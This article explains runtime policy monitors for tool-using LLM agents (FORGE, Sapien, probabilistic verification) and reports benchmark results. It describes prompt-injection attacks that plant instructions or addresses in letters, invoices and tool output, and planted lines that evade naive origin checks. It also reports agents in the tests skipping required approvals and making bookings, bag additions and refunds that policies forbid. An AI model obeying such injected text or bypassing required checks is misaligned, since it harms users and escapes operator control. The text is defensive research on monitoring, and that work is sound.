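The first policy reproduces the one in FIDES, an earlier system, and labels the agent's whole context. Once the agent has read something untrusted, it may not take any consequential action. The agent may send confidential content only to cleared destinations. If Maya asks ap1 to read a supplier's letter and then email Alice that it has arrived, this policy blocks the email even though Maya named the action and the recipient.

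The second policy checks where each argument came from, much as Agenra does for an email's body and address. After reading the letter, ap1 may still email Alice, because her name came from Maya's request, but it may not email an address that appears only in the letter. The user must also have asked for the kind of effect the action would have, such as a deletion or a payment.

Some requests identify their target only indirectly, such as "delete the largest file". The policy finds the largest file in the folder listing and requires the agent's argument to match it. Checking where the file's name came from wouldn't identify the right file, because every name comes from the same listing. After the agent deletes the largest file and lists the folder again, another file is the largest, and a rule that accepted a match with any listing would let the agent delete that one too. The policy therefore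 refuses the call if any listing in the session shows a different file as the largest.

The rule about recipients checks each recipient in the call, so a call with none would pass. Another rule therefore refuses a tainted call if the tool normally takes a recipient and the agent left it out.

In all four configurations below, the system also repeated the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results.

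| Added defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Mean time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 5.9 s |
| Allowlist of tools for the task | 3.1% | 73.4% | 6.4 s |
| Datalog policy on the whole context | 0.6% | 33.2% | 10.2 s |
| Datalog policy on each argument | 0.9% | 62.5% | 7.7 s |

The two Datalog policies stopped attacks about equally well, since the difference between 0.6% and 0.9% is within the margin of error. But the agent completed only a third of the ordinary tasks with the context policy and nearly twice as many with the argument policy. Even with the argument policy, it completed about a quarter fewer tasks than with the repeated request alone.

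Even these low attack rates include attacks that had no effect. For one task in a simulated workplace chat, AgentDojo counts an attack as successful if the agent attempts the attacker's calls, even if they are blocked. The monitor had blocked all of these calls. After correcting for this, Palumbo and colleagues counted 12 successful attacks in 4,745 runs under the context policy and 10 under the argument policy.

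When the monitor refused a call, the agent usually did not complete the task. Under the argument policy, the monitor refused at least one call in 151 of the ordinary runs, and the agent completed 36 of those. Under the context policy, it completed 10 of the 287 ordinary runs with a refusal. Models far stronger than GPT-4o now exist, and they might recover from refusals more often and resist more of the attacks on their own, so neither column of percentages is a reliable forecast for a current agent.

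### Customer service and drug safety

The customer-service tests used newer models and involved no attackers. In τ²-Bench, an agent gets an airline's or a shop's policy and deals with a simulated customer, who may press for something the policy forbids. Palumbo and colleagues ran all 164 tasks four times with each of three models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview), both with and without FORGE, for 1,968 trials in each condition. The agent's prompt included the written policy in both conditions.

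FORGE refused 93 calls in the airline trials and 153 in the shop trials. Agents had tried to cancel bookings that didn't qualify, add bags that nobody requested, and send refunds to the wrong place. They still completed the task in 52 of the 68 airline trials and 108 of the 131 shop trials in which a call was refused.

To estimate the effect on success, they separated the task-model combinations where FORGE refused something from those where it refused nothing.

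| Domain | FORGE refused a call | Success without FORGE | Success with FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | yes | 38.6% | 69.7% |
| Airline | no | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Shop | yes | 74.0% | 82.3% |
| Shop | no | 89.5% | 88.8% |

Almost all the improvement appears where the monitor intervened, as one would expect if refusals steered agents away from mistakes. When the groups are weighted by size, overall success rose from about 75% to 81% for the airline and from 86% to 87% for the shop. These gains are much smaller than those first reported for PCAS, where the average pass rate rose from 48% to 93%, but that test used only six tasks, each chosen because it was likely to provoke a particular violation.

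Success rates also miss some violations, because the benchmark mainly grades the final state of the database. In the shop trials without FORGE, agents looked up products 32 times before the customer had logged in, which the policy forbids. These lookups occurred in 17 trials, 13 of which still received full marks. FORGE can also miss violations when its rules are incomplete. Both written policies allow only one tool call at a time, but the Datalog rules omitted this limit, and agents exceeded it equally often with and without the monitor.

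The last test involved a rule that unlocks a call. MALADE is a group of agents that assesses whether a kind of drug causes a given health problem. One of them looks up drug labels in a database run by the US Food and Drug Administration, and the policy requires it to get approval first:

```
allow(C) :- queries_fda(C), depends_same_agent(C, R), approves(R).
```

The approval rule is a definite clause, so a lost record of an approval can only cause a refusal. In 15 trials without FORGE, agents queried the database 40 times without approval. With FORGE, the monitor blocked all 40 unauthorised attempts, after which the agents requested approval and continued. The agents reached the correct conclusion in all 15 trials, with or without FORGE. The labels are public, so the unapproved queries did no harm, and the test shows only that agents skip a required step and can recover when a monitor enforces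 it.

FORGE added time mainly through extra model calls after a refusal, since the monitor's own decisions take under a millisecond. The average MALADE trial took 67.3 seconds with FORGE and 59.4 seconds without it.

### What the guarantee assumes

FORGE guarantees that no forbidden action can run, but the guarantee holds only if the monitor checks every channel through which an agent can act and the graph records events faithfully.

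In AgentDojo, the monitor does not check the agent's final answer to the user, because the agent can give it without calling a tool. All the attacks that remained after the correction aimed to make the agent recommend the attacker's hotel in that answer. A company that cares about such answers would have to treat sending them as another action to check. Any company using the monitor also has to connect it to each new framework, because the guarantee does not cover tools that run through unwrapped functions.

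Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that when several tasks run at once, the monitor may decide before the graph includes every relevant event. Under a taint rule, a late event has the same effect as a missing edge. The AgentDojo policy also did not enforce some conditions that users placed on their choices, such as a price limit.

An attacker can also try to falsify the record. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo and other benchmarks through a monitor. Rules that used the origin of data distinguished attacks from ordinary work better than rules that didn't. But a single planted line made a naive origin check miss 94 to 99% of the runs it should have flagged. Tying each value's origin to the lookup that returned the value prevented this without missing more attacks or raising more false alarms.

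### Sapien's patterns over sequences of calls

FORGE's policies stay fixed while users' requests change. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, have a language model write a policy for each request before the agent starts, as Conseca does. A Sapien policy describes the permitted sequences of calls. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", a simplified version would be:

```
read_invoices@inv . send_money(to = "Acme", amount = listed_in(inv))
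```

The dot means "then", and `@inv` stores the result of the first call so a later check can use it. The agent must read the invoices first, pay Acme and nobody else, and pay an amount that appears in the list. The pattern contains only one payment, so the monitor refuses a second.

Definite clauses could express most of this policy, but not the last part. If the invoice list permits a payment to Acme, it still permits one after the agent has paid, because under definite clauses a new event cannot remove a permission. FORGE can stop the second payment with a deny rule that refers to the first. Its shop policy uses this kind of rule to block further changes to an order.

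Sapien also handles tasks whose steps can occur in any order. Suppose a user asks an agent to forward Acme's invoice and answer a question from Bob. The agent searches the inbox twice, and either search could be for either job. The monitor keeps both interpretations until the agent forwards a message, then drops the one in which that message isn't Acme's invoice.

Some requests refer to instructions that the agent has not yet read, such as "do the tasks on my to-do list". Sapien first permits only a call to fetch the list, then has the model write the rest of the policy from the list's contents. An attacker who can edit the list can therefore influence the policy, although they could also simply add a malicious task.

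Tiffany and colleagues tested four models newer than GPT-4o: Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash. With Sapien, the agents completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than without any policy. They also used Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks with more than 600 tools. They ran its full set of 108 tasks only with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the success rate stayed within 4% of the unrestricted agent's.

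They measured security by assuming that an attacker already controlled the agent and checking whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal.

| Benchmark | Attacks ruled out by a tool allowlist | Attacks ruled out by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 82.7 to 86.8% | 93.2 to 95.2% |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |

These figures are not directly comparable with FORGE's attack success rates of less than 1%. Palumbo and colleagues counted attacks that succeeded against a particular model, which resists some attacks on its own, while Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the model resists none. The Toolathlon attacks were harder to rule out because they used tools that the task needed.

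More than four-fifths of the attacks that Sapien could not rule out depended on the meaning of text, usually text that the agent wrote. A pattern can require ap1 to read invoice7 and then send one email to the auditor, but it cannot determine whether the email summarises the invoice faithfully. Sapien can use a language model to check this, and if the model wrongly approves the email, the pattern still fixes the recipient and the number of emails. The security test assumed that an attacker could fool every such check. FORGE's taint rules refuse the email whenever its history contains a forbidden combination of sources. They don't need to judge the text, but they also block faithful summaries.

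Toolathlon tasks lasted 679 seconds on average with Sapien and 548 without it. Sapien spent 148 seconds of each task writing the policy, while the monitor's ordinary checks took less than a millisecond. On AgentDojo's shorter tasks, writing the policy took about two-thirds of the total time.

### When a label is uncertain

The taint rules treat every file as either secret or not secret, but a company may have to rely on a classifier that is sometimes wrong. In one of FORGE's deployments, a language model judges whether a reply about somebody's calendar reveals why that person is busy. If the model misses a mention of a medical appointment, the rules let the reply through.

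The usual way to turn a classifier's estimate into a fact is to choose a cut-off. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* gives an example in which an outside call depends on two messages, one with an estimated 45% chance of containing protected information and the other with a 25% chance. With a cut-off of 50%, the monitor treats both as safe and permits the call. But the chance that at least one contains protected information is about 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70% if they are not.

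The alternative is to keep the probabilities and calculate the risk of the whole call. In the paper's main example, an agent removes sensitive data from file a, joins the result to file b, copies it and sends the copy to a vendor. Here i1 is the redacted file, i2 the joined file and res the copy:

```
sensitive(i1)  :- sensitive(a), redact_fail.
sensitive(i2)  :- sensitive(i1).
sensitive(i2)  :- sensitive(b).
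sensitive(res) :- sensitive(i2).
```

File a is sensitive with probability 0.9 and file b with probability 0.2, and the redaction fails with probability 0.1. Each of these three facts can be true or false, which gives eight combinations. The rules are definite clauses, so each combination has exactly one least model. The risk is the total probability of the combinations whose least model contains `sensitive(res)`.

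To calculate this total, we need to know how the three facts are related. If they are independent, the redacted file is sensitive with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the copy with probability 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272. If the redaction instead fails only when file a is sensitive and file b is not, the redacted file is sensitive with probability 0.1, and the copy with probability 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A monitor that blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more would permit the call under the first calculation and block it under the second.

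Assuming that errors are independent is especially poor when an agent uses the same tool twice. If a redaction tool misses a tenth of sensitive files, two passes with independent errors would miss a hundredth. But the second pass may miss the same files as the first, which would leave the miss rate at a tenth.

The exact worst case is slow to compute because the number of combinations doubles with each uncertain fact. The method therefore calculates an upper bound from the probabilities of single facts and pairs of facts. Since this bound is never below the true worst case, the approximation can cause unnecessary refusals but cannot let a risky call through.

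The researchers tested the method on recorded sequences of commands and tool calls, without running any agents. On 197 sequences of shell commands, with a risk limit of 20%, it blocked every call that exceeded the limit and no others. A calculation that assumed independence caught 60% of the calls over the limit, and the best simple cut-off caught 72%. The method took an average of 0.22 seconds per sequence, which is longer than FORGE takes but short compared with the time a model takes to reply.

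The test used randomly generated probabilities and took its correct answers from the exact worst-case calculation, which was feasible because the sequences were small. The results therefore show that the approximation is close to the exact bound, but not how often the blocked calls would have leaked anything.

The worst-case bound becomes less useful as a session grows. If an email depends on 20 messages, each with a 5% chance of containing something secret, the worst-case chance that at least one does is 100%, and the monitor would have to refuse the email or ask a person. Information about how the errors are related can lower the bound, but somebody has to supply it.

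The method also assumes that attackers cannot change the error rates. A company might test its redaction tool on thousands of ordinary invoices and find that it fails on one in ten. But a supplier who knows how the tool works could write an invoice on which it always fails, and the monitor would still use a failure probability of 0.1.
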